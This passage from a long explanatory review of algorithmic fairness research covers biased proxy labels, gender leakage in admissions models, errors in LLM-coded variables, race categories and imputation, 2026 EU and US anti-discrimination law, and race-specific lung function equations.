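Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate the rule with an artificial model of arrests. The model describes each person by their past and future behaviour, their number of past and future arrests, and their neighbourhood, represented by how heavily police patrol it. Each variable has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Neighbourhood affects arrests with strength α, behaviour affects arrests with strength γ, and past and future behaviour are linked with strength δ.

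Suppose that neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour and that the other three numbers are all 0.4. Among people with the same past arrests, the covariances with neighbourhood are

future arrests: α(1 − α² − γ²δ) = 0.4 × 0.776 ≈ +0.31

future behaviour: −αγδ = −0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 ≈ −0.06

The first is positive because heavier patrols will keep producing more arrests. The second is negative because the same record reflects fewer offences in a heavily patrolled area, and people who offended less in the past tend to offend less in the future. The model's formulas also give the average squared error for each set of inputs when the developer trains on arrests.

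| Inputs | Error against future arrests | Error against future behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None (everyone gets the average score) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Past arrests | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.84 | 1.14 |

The fuller model in the last row predicts behaviour worse than giving everybody the same score would. A developer who can see only arrests would miss this and be pleased with the result.

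The answer can change if neighbourhood does affect behaviour. By the same formulas, the two covariances have opposite signs until that effect reaches about 0.09. Leaving neighbourhood out gives the smaller error until the effect reaches about 0.38, which is almost as strong as the effect of policing on arrests. Beyond that point, the model should include neighbourhood.

#### Tests on arrest and health data

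The researchers then used records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county from 2013 to 2019. One model predicted new arrests from age and past arrests, and another also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody knows who went on to offend, so the researchers simulated future offences under a range of assumptions. The model without the district variable did better when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed districts offended less than people of the same age and record arrested elsewhere, and the model with it did better when they assumed that they offended sufficiently more. The researchers could not tell from the real arrest data which assumption was correct.

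Health data allow a better test because they contain a measure of illness as well as the biased label. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues went back to the care management study, in which medical costs had stood in for medical need. They trained two models to predict future costs, one with 150 inputs, including past costs, age, sex and race, and one with 128 inputs, all about the patient's current health. For each model, they then counted how many of the selected patients had at least three chronic conditions the following year.

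At every programme size tested, the smaller model identified more of these patients and enrolled more Black patients. The larger model tended to select patients who were likely to be expensive, and those patients were disproportionately white. In this case, leaving out the extra inputs improved both accuracy and equity.

The test used a synthetic copy of the hospital's records, which the original researchers had released in place of the real ones to protect patients' privacy. It also removed 22 inputs together, so it does not show which of them caused the harm. A hospital that has a good measure of illness should use it as the label instead of dropping inputs. Dropping inputs is mainly useful to an organisation that has no better label than the proxy, but such an organisation cannot check the rule directly. It can calculate an input's covariance with the label, but not with the true outcome,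 which it has never observed.

Under this rule, developers must therefore justify their inputs with an argument about causes instead of relying only on statistics. They have to say why they think police patrols or past spending relate to the outcome they care about, and someone who knows the field may disagree. Developers can at least repeat the calculation under several assumptions to see whether the decision changes. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues advise particular caution about inputs with no direct bearing on the risk, which usually add little and can do harm.

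### Replacing an application's text with criteria

The rule states when a developer should drop an input but gives no method for finding such inputs. This gap is serious for models that read text, because their inputs are not separate facts. In a study released in May 2026 and since revised, Isley and colleagues try to fill the gap by choosing what to keep instead.

The researchers used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated these scores as the truth. They then added an artificial bias by raising each man's score by a random amount averaging *b* points and lowering each woman's by a similar amount, with *b* ranging from 0 to 2.5. They trained models on the altered scores and checked the results against the original scores.

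The first models used text embeddings, in which a language model represents each application as a list of about 1,000 numbers. The researchers left out gender, but the embeddings still contained information about it. A model trained to recognise gender from them had an AUC of 0.996. Race could also be predicted from the embeddings among American applicants, with an AUC of 0.919.

The researchers derived a formula for how much of the bias a model will pick up:

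bias in the model = bias without the added advantage + 2*b* × *s*

Here *s* is how much the model's estimated chance that an applicant is male changes when the same application is rewritten with a man's details instead of a woman's. If the inputs contain no information about gender, *s* is 0 and the model cannot learn the added bias. For the embeddings *s* was 0.91, so the model learned nearly all of it. At *b* = 2.5 the formula adds about 4.6 points in men's favour on a 16-point range. When the researchers admitted the top fifth of applicants by predicted score, the share of women fell almost to zero, and the original scores of the admitted class also fell.

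#### Three ways to remove gender from the text

Even after names, pronouns, sororities and other signs of gender were blanked out before the embeddings were made, a model could still recognise gender from what remained, with an AUC of 0.813. A model trained on the biased scores can use that remaining signal. This is the same problem as with the three facts, but with a thousand numbers.

Another method adjusts the numbers until they are unrelated to gender. If it works fully, men and women will be admitted at equal rates, which is unfair to whichever group has the stronger applicants that year. Isley and colleagues add that it may count as illegal balancing in the United States.

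They also tried averaging each applicant's score over a male and a female version of the same application. This ensures that changing the apparent gender doesn't affect the score, but it admitted fewer women and a weaker class than the method they finally preferred. Even without any added bias, the embedding models had slightly favoured women, apparently because signs of gender were a proxy for real strengths not reflected in the numbers. Averaging removed that advantage without accounting for those strengths in another way.

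#### The 396 criteria

The researchers preferred a method that replaces the embeddings with 396 criteria that admissions officers consider relevant, such as grades in particular courses, time spent in different sectors and the strength of a recommendation. They drew up the list with the admissions staff, and 335 of the criteria came from transcripts. A language model then read each application and filled in the values, and the researchers trained their prediction model on the results.

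Gender was much harder to recover from the criteria, with an AUC of 0.617. Changing an applicant's apparent gender made almost no difference to the predicted score at any level of added bias. This method admitted classes with better gender balance and higher original scores than any other method did. Adding the embeddings back made the model better at predicting the biased scores and worse at predicting the original ones, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' result would suggest.

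The comparison somewhat favours the criteria, because the researchers built them from the guide that officers had used to produce the original scores. A further check partly addresses this problem. For students who had enrolled in 2024, the researchers used first-year grades in quantitative courses as the benchmark instead of the original scores, and the criteria again selected stronger students than the embeddings did.

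Bias is harder to prevent when it works through a legitimate criterion. In another test the researchers rewarded economics, business and engineering majors, most of whom were men, and penalised everyone else. The model still passed the test of changing the apparent gender, and it admitted more women than the embedding models did. But an applicant's major was one of the criteria, so the model learned to overvalue it. As the reward grew, the quality of the admitted class eventually fell below that of the embedding models. Changing the other inputs cannot prevent this as long as the major is included, and a programme that teaches economics may have good reasons to include it.

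The evidence comes from one programme, and the researchers designed the bias themselves. Real prejudice may be less regular. Drawing up the criteria also took a lot of work, including sitting in on committee discussions and going back to officers whenever the model's scores differed sharply from theirs.

### Errors in variables that language models code

The admissions method also depends on the language model coding each file correctly, and Isley and colleagues did not repeat the coding with a second model. Researchers now use language models to code variables from millions of documents, and the models' errors may not be random. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, examined 35,618 LinkedIn job postings that a fairly small language model had marked as remote or not remote.

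The jobs the model labeled as remote nearly always were, and it mislabeled fewer than 1 percent of other jobs as remote. But it missed 55 percent of the remote jobs, and those paid about 8 percent more than similar ones it caught. It tended to catch short postings that mentioned remote work at the top and miss long ones that mentioned it once, and long postings were usually for better-paid jobs. As a result, remote jobs appeared to pay about 9 percent more than others, when the corrected figure was about 15 percent. Coding more postings with the same model would have narrowed the margin of error without removing this bias.

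The usual check of rereading a sample of the records the model marked would have found almost no errors. Farahat recommends also rereading unmarked records, with the salary hidden so that it cannot influence the readers. Rereading unmarked records takes a lot of work because the missed cases are scattered among a very large number of them. In the largest group of unmarked postings, one reader's judgement could represent 300 records.

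## Defining the groups to be compared

An auditor can find a disparity only between groups that someone has defined and recorded. In the admissions study, the researchers hid gender from their models but kept it in a separate column, so they could see that almost no women remained in the admitted class. If a lender's files don't record disability, its model could reject every disabled applicant and no test on those files would reveal it.

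### Who decides a person's group

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a score for predicting reoffending, gave high scores to Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, at different rates. Researchers have argued about its analysis ever since. According to Hanna and colleagues, one of the journalists said he did not know how the county had determined each defendant's race. Unlike the census, the sheriff's data treated "Hispanic" as a race, so a Black Cuban defendant could be recorded as Black or Hispanic, but not both.

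Race can mean several different things in a dataset. The list below is part of one that Hanna and colleagues adapted from the sociologist Wendy Roth.

| What the entry reflects | Usual way to measure it | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| The box a person ticks | A form with fixed options | Population change, rates of illness |
| How a person looks to a stranger | An interviewer's first impression | Racial profiling |
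| How a person seems after some contact | An interviewer's judgement after hearing a name or accent | Discrimination in housing and at work |
| How a person thinks others see them | "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination |
| Physical features | A scale of skin colour, for example | Discrimination based on appearance |

A police officer deciding whether to stop a driver reacts to what he can see. In a study of stops, a stranger's guess about which group the driver belongs to may therefore be a better measure than the driver's own answer, though guessing would be a poor way to count who has diabetes.

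Official documents may contain any of these, and often nobody notes which. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* (Hudson, van Staden and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of electronic health records with patients' own answers. The records correctly identified 70.9 percent of Black patients and 83.8 percent of Hispanic patients. A hospital that used these records to audit its care would leave nearly three in ten of its Black patients out of the Black group.

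### Broad categories and combinations

In 1977 the US Office of Management and Budget gave federal agencies five standard groups, one of which covered both Asians and Pacific Islanders. It separated Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders from Asians in 1997. In 2024 it added a Middle Eastern or North African category for people whom the earlier standard had counted as white. If a bank's old files list all Lebanese Americans only as white, analysts can't tell from those files how the bank treated them.

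A broad category can also give an average that fits almost nobody in it. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. They grouped faces by skin tone because they considered race labels unstable. One product, Face++, was wrong for 16.5 percent of darker-skinned people, but the error rate was 0.7 percent for men in that group and 34.5 percent for women. An auditor who compared only darker and lighter faces would have thought the software had moderate trouble with darker-skinned people of both sexes.

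Finer groups are harder to compare reliably, because each contains fewer people and there are more of them to test. Seven racial categories, two sexes and four age bands make 56 groups. If each test has a one in twenty chance of a false alarm, an auditor should expect about three alarms from a system that treats everyone alike. Auditors can reduce this problem by choosing the combinations beforehand, for a stated reason, and checking any surprising result on new data.

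### People who change group

Hudson and colleagues also report a study of surveys that asked the same American adults about their race several years apart. About 4 percent of people who first called themselves white or Black gave a different answer later. The figure was 12 percent for Asian people, 20 percent for Hispanic people and 52 percent for people who had reported mixed race.

Some of these changes can do harm because they are related to how institutions treat people. Hanna and colleagues cite research in which people who had lost a job or gone to prison became more likely to describe themselves as belonging to a darker group.

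Suppose a lender refuses 200 of 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, A and B. Later, the records list 20 of the refused applicants from group A under group B. The file now shows 180 refusals among 980 people in group A, or 18.4 percent, and 220 among 1,020 in group B, or 21.6 percent. The lender refused both groups at the same rate, but an auditor will find a gap of 3.2 points. Using the group recorded before the decision avoids this error.

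### Race as a product of institutions

Hanna and colleagues argue that researchers on algorithmic fairness treat race as a fixed trait, like blood type, when it is better understood as something that institutions produce. A 1790 law limited American naturalisation to "free white" people, so courts had to rule on who was white. Before 1952, lawyers cited Iranians both to support and to oppose other applicants' claims to be white. Census interviewers decided a person's race until 1960, when people began to state it themselves. Race is still real, because governments drew the lines between groups and what happened to people depended on the group in which they were placed.

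If a comparison shows that Black patients get worse care, an analyst who thinks of race as a trait may look for the cause in the patients, while Hanna and colleagues would look for the practices that treat people in that category worse. Hudson and colleagues describe research by Baicker and colleagues, which found that the quality of care Black patients received fell as the Black share of an area's population rose, and that it fell for white patients too. White people with diabetes, for instance, were less likely to have a yearly eye examination in areas with more Black residents. A comparison by race alone would count these white patients among the well served, and it might lead a hospital to retrain its doctors when the area needed better clinics.

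Hanna and colleagues also want researchers to explain where their categories came from, to collect more than one measure of race where possible, and to start from the harms that affected people describe. They add that an analyst can sometimes skip the racial comparison, and cite a review of predictive policing by Richardson and colleagues that examined unlawful police practices rather than differences between the scores of Black and white residents.

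Benthall and Haynes fear that using racial categories entrenches them, so they propose that software derive new groups from patterns of segregation. Hanna and colleagues reply that people will still read such groups as races, and that groups built from housing patterns may make little sense in a study of courts or schools. Their objection seems right, because a prejudiced landlord acts on the familiar categories, and an audit that lacks them will have trouble detecting his discrimination.

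Their paper makes an argument but does not test how much an audit's results would change. It cites a comparison by Howell and Emerson of five ways to measure race, each of which gave a different picture of inequality. An ordinary self-report with five categories explained the most variation in income, housing and health, so a standard question on a form may be good enough for many audits.

### Harm from missing data and from misused data

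In *Structural Racism, Health Inequities, and the Two-Edged Sword of Data*, the epidemiologist Nancy Krieger (2021) argues that racial data can both help and harm, taking her main examples from the COVID-19 pandemic. Early on, the US government published little about which racial groups were falling ill. Congress then required reporting by race from August 2020, but did nothing to enforce it. Krieger's team found that 43 percent of the new cases added to the federal list between 28 August and 16 September had no entry for race or ethnicity. Communities that wanted resources for prevention could not use those cases to show their need.

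Her example of misuse is a set of figures the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published in May 2020, in which white people made up a larger share of deaths than of the population, and Black people a smaller share. Reports from hospitals and cities indicated the opposite. The agency had weighted each county's population by the county's share of deaths before making the comparison.

In a hypothetical state, the city and the countryside have 100,000 people each. Black people make up half of the city's residents and a tenth of the countryside's. The city has 80 deaths, 40 of them among Black residents, and the countryside has 20, 2 of them among Black residents. Black people are therefore 30 percent of the state's population and 42 percent of its dead. The agency's weights count the city, which had 80 of the 100 deaths, as 80 percent of the population. This raises the Black share of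 the weighted population to 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10, or 42 percent, and the disparity disappears.

The agency said it wanted to correct for the unusual racial make-up of the places the virus reached first. Its method shows whether Black people died more often than white people in the same county. Krieger objects that this was the wrong question. Segregation put Black people in the places with the most deaths, so removing the effect of place removes part of what the figures should measure.

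The same disagreement existed in the 19th century. In 1859 James McCune Smith, the first Black American with a medical degree, observed that enslaved people and destitute Irish peasants had similarly high rates of rickets, which pointed to poverty as the cause. Samuel Cartwright, a doctor who defended slavery, wrote at length about the supposed biological peculiarities of Black people but never included economic data.

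Krieger proposes two requirements for health data and research that the US government pays for. Researchers would have to explain and justify their racial categories, and analyse individual data on race together with data on social inequality, such as income and segregation. The second requirement would have helped in May 2020 only if someone had also asked the right question.

### Guessing group membership from names and addresses

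Where nobody recorded race, auditors often use imputed group membership, a guess based on other data. The usual American method combines surname and address. For a person with surname *s* who lives in area *g*, the chance of belonging to group *r* is

P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) P(*g* | *r*) / Σ P(*r′* | *s*) P(*g* | *r′*)

where the sum runs over all groups *r′*. Suppose half of the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and that an area is home to 1 percent of the country's Black population but only 0.25 percent of its white population. The chance that a person with that name in that area is Black is 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25), or 80 percent. The method assumes that within a racial group, surnames are unrelated to address. This is not quite true, because relatives often live near each other.

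Even fairly accurate guesses can hide much of a disparity. Suppose a lender approves 80 percent of white applicants and 60 percent of Black applicants. The imputed white group is 95 percent white and the imputed Black group is 70 percent Black, with everyone else in each belonging to the other group. The measured approval rates are

imputed white group: 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 60 = 79 percent

imputed Black group: 0.70 × 60 + 0.30 × 80 = 66 percent

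The true gap of 20 points appears as 13. An auditor who knew how accurate the guesses were could correct this by dividing the measured gap by 0.95 + 0.70 − 1, or 0.65.

The calculation assumes that within each true group, labelling errors are unrelated to approval. But white applicants mislabelled as Black often live in mostly Black areas, which may be poorer. Suppose the method labels 800 applicants white and 200 Black, with the same accuracy as before. The lender approves only half of the 60 white applicants labelled Black, and 75 percent of the 40 Black applicants labelled white. If the true approval rates are still 80 percent for white applicants and 60 percent for Black applicants, the measured rates are 82 and 54 percent. The measured gap is 28 points instead of the true 20, and the auditor who divides it by 0.65 to correct it gets 43.

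#### A test with North Carolina voters

*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, March 2026) examines how these errors affect regression, which auditors use to estimate a gap while holding other factors constant. The researchers used North Carolina's voter register, which includes each voter's self-reported race. They linked about 1.85 million voters to average car insurance prices for their postcode, age and sex, then estimated each voter's race from first name, surname and address.

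Of the voters the method labelled Black, 74 percent had reported being Black, and of those it labelled white, 86 percent had reported being white. But it labelled about a third of all Black voters white. The table gives the dollar gap between each group's average monthly premium and that of white voters. The middle column isolates the effect of mixing the groups, as in the first lending example.

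| Group | Self-reported race | Mixing alone | Imputed race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |

If imputing race had only mixed the groups together, the measured premium gap for Black people would have shrunk by about a third. Instead, the gap was nearly 30 percent too large, because the imputation errors were related to price. The errors were larger in postcodes where one race predominated, and they remained linked to premiums after the researchers accounted for racial make-up, income, poverty and unemployment. After adjustment for age, sex and these local conditions, the gap was 1.74 dollars with self-reported race and 2.27 dollars with imputed race.

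Xin and colleagues also prove that mixing the groups must shrink the measured differences between them if the errors balance, meaning that as many Black people are labelled white as white people are labelled Black. They describe the errors in North Carolina as roughly balanced, although 140,072 Black voters were labelled white and only 82,036 white voters were labelled Black. The premiums were also averages for a standard driver, which vary only by postcode, age and sex. Because the guesses of race also depend on address, they were especially likely to be related to these premiums, and an audit of the prices that individual drivers pay might show less distortion. The researchers advise using imputed race to spot possible problems, not as a definitive measure of discrimination.

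### The dispute over collecting group data

Asking people would be more accurate, but companies seldom do. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2021) interviewed 38 practitioners from 26 organisations, most of them technology companies. Almost all said a lack of demographic data was a significant barrier to testing for bias. They usually had customers' age and gender, but few had data on race outside employment, health care and some financial services. One said that people reviewing the team's assessments always asked where the data on race was.

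The interviewees described company policies against collecting more data than a product needs and legal departments that preferred to avoid sensitive data. In *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) add another reason: a company that discovers discrimination and has no plan to fix it may face legal liability.

Andrus and Villeneuve describe the harms that collecting demographic data can cause, though they do not oppose all collection. A record of someone's religion or ethnicity makes it easier to discriminate against them. Governments can use such records to find people to detain or deport, and a country of birth or a first language may be enough to suggest immigration status. A form may have no category that fits a person, and people have no say when a company infers their category, as Facebook did with its users' "ethnic affinity". Collecting data for fairness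 can also extend the surveillance of groups that institutions already watch closely.

Fear of these uses can also damage the data. Hanna and colleagues note that the US government's attempt to add a citizenship question to the census risked discouraging Latino residents from taking part.

Most of these dangers are greatest when the organisation making the decisions keeps a permanent record of every named person's group. An audit often doesn't require such a record. A lender could instead ask a random sample of a few thousand applicants for their group and have an outside body hold the answers, as Xin and colleagues also suggest. However, people who expect mistreatment may be the least willing to answer, and the sample will then understate the problem. Collection is also hard to justify if nobody has to act on the result, because people then bear the risk without benefiting.

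### The law in late 2026

European data protection law allows organisations to process data on race, religion, health and sexuality only under strict conditions. The EU's AI Act of 2024 added an exception for finding and correcting bias, but only for providers of "high-risk" systems. IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* explains that a bank developing a model for mortgage decisions could presumably use it, while a dating app could not.

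The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, replaced that exception with a wider one, Article 4a. Providers of other AI systems may now use the exception, as may deployers, the organisations that use a system. The processing must be strictly necessary, and the organisation may not rely on the exception if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be sufficient. It must limit access and reuse, record its reasons, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. It may not pass the data to other parties, which could make it difficult to use an outside auditor.

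The wider exception permits testing but explicitly does not require it. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias, but according to a guide to the changes, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment delayed the high-risk rules by 16 months for listed uses and by 12 months for AI in regulated products. A separate proposal on data protection is not yet law. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), it would make more personal data available for training AI, and EU governments agreed their position on it on 21 October.

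In the United States, the main change is that federal agencies have been removing disparate impact from their rules. Under this legal doctrine, a practice can be unlawful because it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended the harm. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the doctrine as far as possible. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed it from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers programmes that receive federal money. The Interior and Transportation departments followed in the first half of 2026, and LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* reports that the health department did the same on 24 July.

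A Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for disparate impact claims. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, the rule reversed a standard dating from 1977. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that mortgage lenders still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and that the rule does not change state laws.

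Group data can still matter in federal cases about intentional discrimination. HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) describes a Justice Department opinion that disparities may be evidence of intent but cannot establish liability by themselves.

Federal law requires mortgage lenders to collect and report applicants' race and ethnicity, but generally bars lenders from collecting them for other kinds of credit. An auditor of car loans therefore usually has to infer applicants' race from other data. The federal bureau that once brought cases on such evidence now looks for direct proof of intent to discriminate.

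## Turning research findings into rules

When records do include race, researchers can compare group averages, and a difference between those averages may become part of a rule applied to individuals. In *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026) report that at least 42 clinical calculators have used race or ethnicity. Their main example is the lung function test, which doctors, employers and benefit offices rely on.

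In a lung test called spirometry, a person takes a deep breath and blows as hard as possible into a machine. The machine records the total volume of air exhaled (forced vital capacity, or FVC) and the volume exhaled in the first second (FEV1). Tall people have bigger lungs and volumes fall with age, so a figure in litres means little by itself. Doctors compare it with the value expected in a healthy person of the same age, sex and height, which they calculate with a reference equation. For decades, many of these equations also used race.

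### From a population average to a cut-off

Black Americans have lower lung volumes on average than white Americans of the same age, sex and height. Researchers have found this repeatedly. Samuel Cartwright, a doctor who defended slavery, reported a "deficiency" of 20 percent, and modern studies of healthy people put the gap in FEV1 at up to 10 to 15 percent. These studies show a difference in averages but not its cause, and many Black people have larger lungs than many white people.

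Researchers then treated the gap as natural. In 1974 Rossiter and Weill compared Black and white asbestos workers and proposed a correction factor of 1.132, which lowered the expected lung volume for Black patients by about 12 percent. They had measured the gap, but they attributed it to body build and assumed it was harmless. According to *Race-specific spirometry equations may overestimate asthma control in Black children and adolescents*, later studies failed to explain the gap by body proportions. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* notes that genetic ancestry contributes to differences in lung function, but that race is no substitute for ancestry and environmental exposures also matter. Adibi and Sadatsafavi cite an estimate from their earlier study that social and environmental conditions account for 26 percent of the Black–white gap in FEV1, but the cause of the rest is unsettled.

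Researchers tried to keep disease out of the lung function equations by using only people who had never smoked and had no symptoms. But a child who grows up in polluted air may become an adult with small lungs and no symptoms. The researchers had data showing that these volunteers felt well, but they assumed that the volunteers' lungs had developed as fully as they could have.

The difference gained authority through published recommendations and equations. In 1990 a survey of 181 laboratories in the United States and Canada found that 53 percent made no ethnic correction. From 2005 the American Thoracic Society and the European Respiratory Society, the leading professional bodies, recommended race-specific equations. In 2012 the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI) published the GLI-2012 equations, with different expected values for white, Black, Northeast Asian and Southeast Asian people.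 A well-made equation accurately describes the average of the people in its data, but calling that average "normal" is a judgement.

Manufacturers then put the equations into their machines. *Race-Specific and Race-Neutral Equations for Lung Function and Asthma Diagnosis* reports that American spirometers applied an adjustment of 10 to 15 percent for people labelled Black and 4 to 6 percent for people labelled Asian. A doctor who sees only the final percentage has no reason to think about the assumption behind it.

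The last step in turning findings into a rule is choosing a cut-off. For lung function, doctors often use the lower limit of normal, the value that only 5 percent of healthy people fall below, while many official rules use a fixed share of the expected value, such as 80 percent. The rules assume that one definition of normal suits diagnosis, compensation and hiring alike. In 1978 an American safety standard for workers exposed to cotton dust required a race adjustment so that employers would not turn away Black applicants, but the same adjustment in a clinic could hide a Black patient's disease.

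### One patient and two equations

Non, Bailey and colleagues (2023), in *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea*, fitted equations with and without race to 3,700 healthy Americans who had never smoked. For a man, with age in years and height in centimetres, the expected FEV1 in litres is

with race: exp(−0.421 − 0.00922 × age + 0.01253 × height − 0.170 if he is Black)

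without race: exp(−0.309 − 0.00966 × age + 0.01177 × height)

Suppose a 50-year-old Black man, 178 centimetres tall, gets out of breath on the stairs. In a breathing test, he blows out 2.70 litres in the first second, 72 percent of his total.

| | Race-specific equation | Equation without race |
|---|---|---|
| Expected FEV1 | 3.25 L | 3.68 L |
| His result as a share of the expected value | 83% | 73% |
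| Lower limit of normal | 2.56 L | 2.80 L |
| Interpretation | Normal | Low |

A white man with the same age, height and result would be at 70 percent under the race-specific equation, so his doctor would investigate no matter which equation the clinic used.

The patient's interests conflict. Under the American Medical Association's 2008 guide to rating impairment, an FEV1 of 65 to 79 percent of the expected value falls in the mildest class of impairment, which can support a claim for compensation. An American standard for firefighters disqualifies someone whose FEV1 is below 80 percent of the expected value if they exhale less than three quarters of the total breath in the first second. The equation without race therefore gives this man a better chance of a diagnosis and of compensation, but it rules him out as a firefighter. With the race-specific equation, his result would be normal and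 he could still apply for the job.

### The assumption in the race-neutral equation

In 2022 the GLI group published a new equation, GLI-Global. It uses the same data as before but leaves out race as an input, and it weights the data so that each of the four racial groups counts equally. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended it for all patients.

People often describe GLI-Global as making no assumption about how far social conditions affect the lungs. Adibi and Sadatsafavi disagree. They calculate how far the new equation moves the expected value for a group towards the value for white people:

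φ = (race-neutral value − group's own value) / (white value − group's own value)

If φ is 0, the equation treats the whole gap as natural, as GLI-2012 did, and if φ is 1, it treats the whole gap as the result of harmful conditions. For the man in the example, the equation without race gives a φ of (3.68 − 3.25) / (3.85 − 3.25), or about 0.72. For GLI-Global, Adibi and Sadatsafavi get a φ of 0.62 for Black adults in a national survey and 0.39 for Asian adults. The estimated shares of the gap that social conditions explain are 0.26 and 0.07, respectively.

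With a φ of 0.26, the man's expected value would be 3.41 litres and he would be at 79 percent of it, just below the firefighters' limit. But a survey can miss harmful exposures, such as those from decades ago, so adopting 0.26 as the right answer would be a mistake. The designers of GLI-Global chose their weights to represent four groups equally, and the 0.62 is a by-product of that choice.

### Evidence on the 2023 change

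Moffett, Bowerman and colleagues (2023), in *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, applied both sets of equations to 8,431 patients at one American medical centre. Under the race-neutral equations, the share of Black patients classed as having restriction, meaning lungs that hold too little air, rose from 26.8 to 37.5 percent, while the share of white patients fell from 22.6 to 18.0 percent. The rate of obstruction, in which air leaves the lungs too slowly, hardly changed, because obstruction is judged by the ratio of FEV1 to FVC and the race adjustment lowers both.

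To count as restricted, a patient needed both a low FVC and a low total lung capacity. The limit for total lung capacity came from white people only and did not change, so all 291 newly classified Black patients must already have been below it. Someone who trusts that limit will see this as confirmation that these patients' lungs are small, but the limit is also another standard that makes no allowance for natural differences between groups.

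Russell, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation*, studied 7,877 patients at an Atlanta hospital, 89 percent of whom were Black. They found that replacing the hospital's existing equations would raise the share of Black patients with an abnormal FEV1 from 37.4 percent to more than half.

#### Do the new diagnoses find real disease?

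A reference equation predicts the lung function a sick person would have if healthy. Nobody can observe that value, so researchers have had to test the equation's predictions for patients indirectly.

One test is whether race-specific results predict symptoms or death better than race-neutral ones. Non and colleagues found no advantage for race-specific results in predicting breathlessness or abnormal chest scans. Other studies agree that the two kinds of equation predict about equally well, but Adibi and Sadatsafavi show that good prediction is no sign that an equation defines health correctly. They tested an absurd equation that assigns everyone the same expected FEV1, whatever their age or height. In people with lung disease or at risk of it, its AUC for death within ten years was 0.787, compared with 0.640 for GLI-Global and 0.604 for GLI-2012. Old people have low lung volumes and are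 more likely to die, so an equation that fails to adjust for age will predict death well.

A comparison at equal volumes is more informative. If low volumes were harmless in Black people, a Black person with a given FVC should tend to live longer than a white person with the same FVC. In 2012 Burney and Hooper found that the risk of death was the same. This is the best evidence against the race-specific equations, but it isn't conclusive, because Black Americans also face other dangers that could cancel out a survival advantage.

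Vyas, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*, followed patients at a Boston hospital over time. The new equation reclassified the FEV1 of 110 Black patients from normal to abnormal. Their FEV1 then fell by 2.06 percent a year, compared with 1.59 percent for Black patients who were normal under both equations and 1.89 percent for those who were abnormal under both. These differences were not statistically significant, although a faster decline is what one would expect if the reclassified patients had real disease. For FVC, the reclassified patients declined no faster than the normal ones. These results do not support the description of the decline as "accelerated" in the paper's summary.

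Zavorsky, Elkinany and colleagues (2025), in *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations*, reach the opposite conclusion. Including race made their equations fit better, and they report that 45 percent of the Black patients whom a race-neutral equation flagged for obstruction were false discoveries. However, they used the race-specific equation as the benchmark, so any disagreement counted against the race-neutral one. The better fit confirms only that average lung function differs between racial groups, which both sides accept.

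### Jobs, surgery, benefits and the pace of adoption

A projection published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024 estimated what a complete switch would do in the United States. Disability payments to Black veterans would rise by about 1.1 billion dollars a year, and payments to white veterans would fall by about half a billion. About 754,000 more Black adults would fail the lung standard for firefighters, while 1.27 million more white adults would pass. (Most of these people have no plans to fight fires, so the job figures show the direction of the change better than its practical size.)

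Surgeons use lung function tests to judge whether a patient can survive losing part of a lung. Michigan Medicine's *Impacts of the removal of race-correction in lung pulmonary function tests* describes research by Bonner, who supports removing race correction but warns that the resulting lower numbers could lead surgeons to withhold cancer operations from Black patients. An operation might be too dangerous for some of these patients but the only cure for others. Surgeons who learned to judge risk from the old percentages will need to learn what the new ones mean.

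Vyas and Levy (2026) report in *From Recommendation to Reality* that the US Department of Veterans Affairs suspended its national switch in response to these two studies. They argue that health systems should switch anyway, because race-specific equations have already delayed the diagnosis of Black patients. They see the change in disability payments as an overdue correction. They also note that the reference values for lung volumes and gas transfer still come only from people of European descent.

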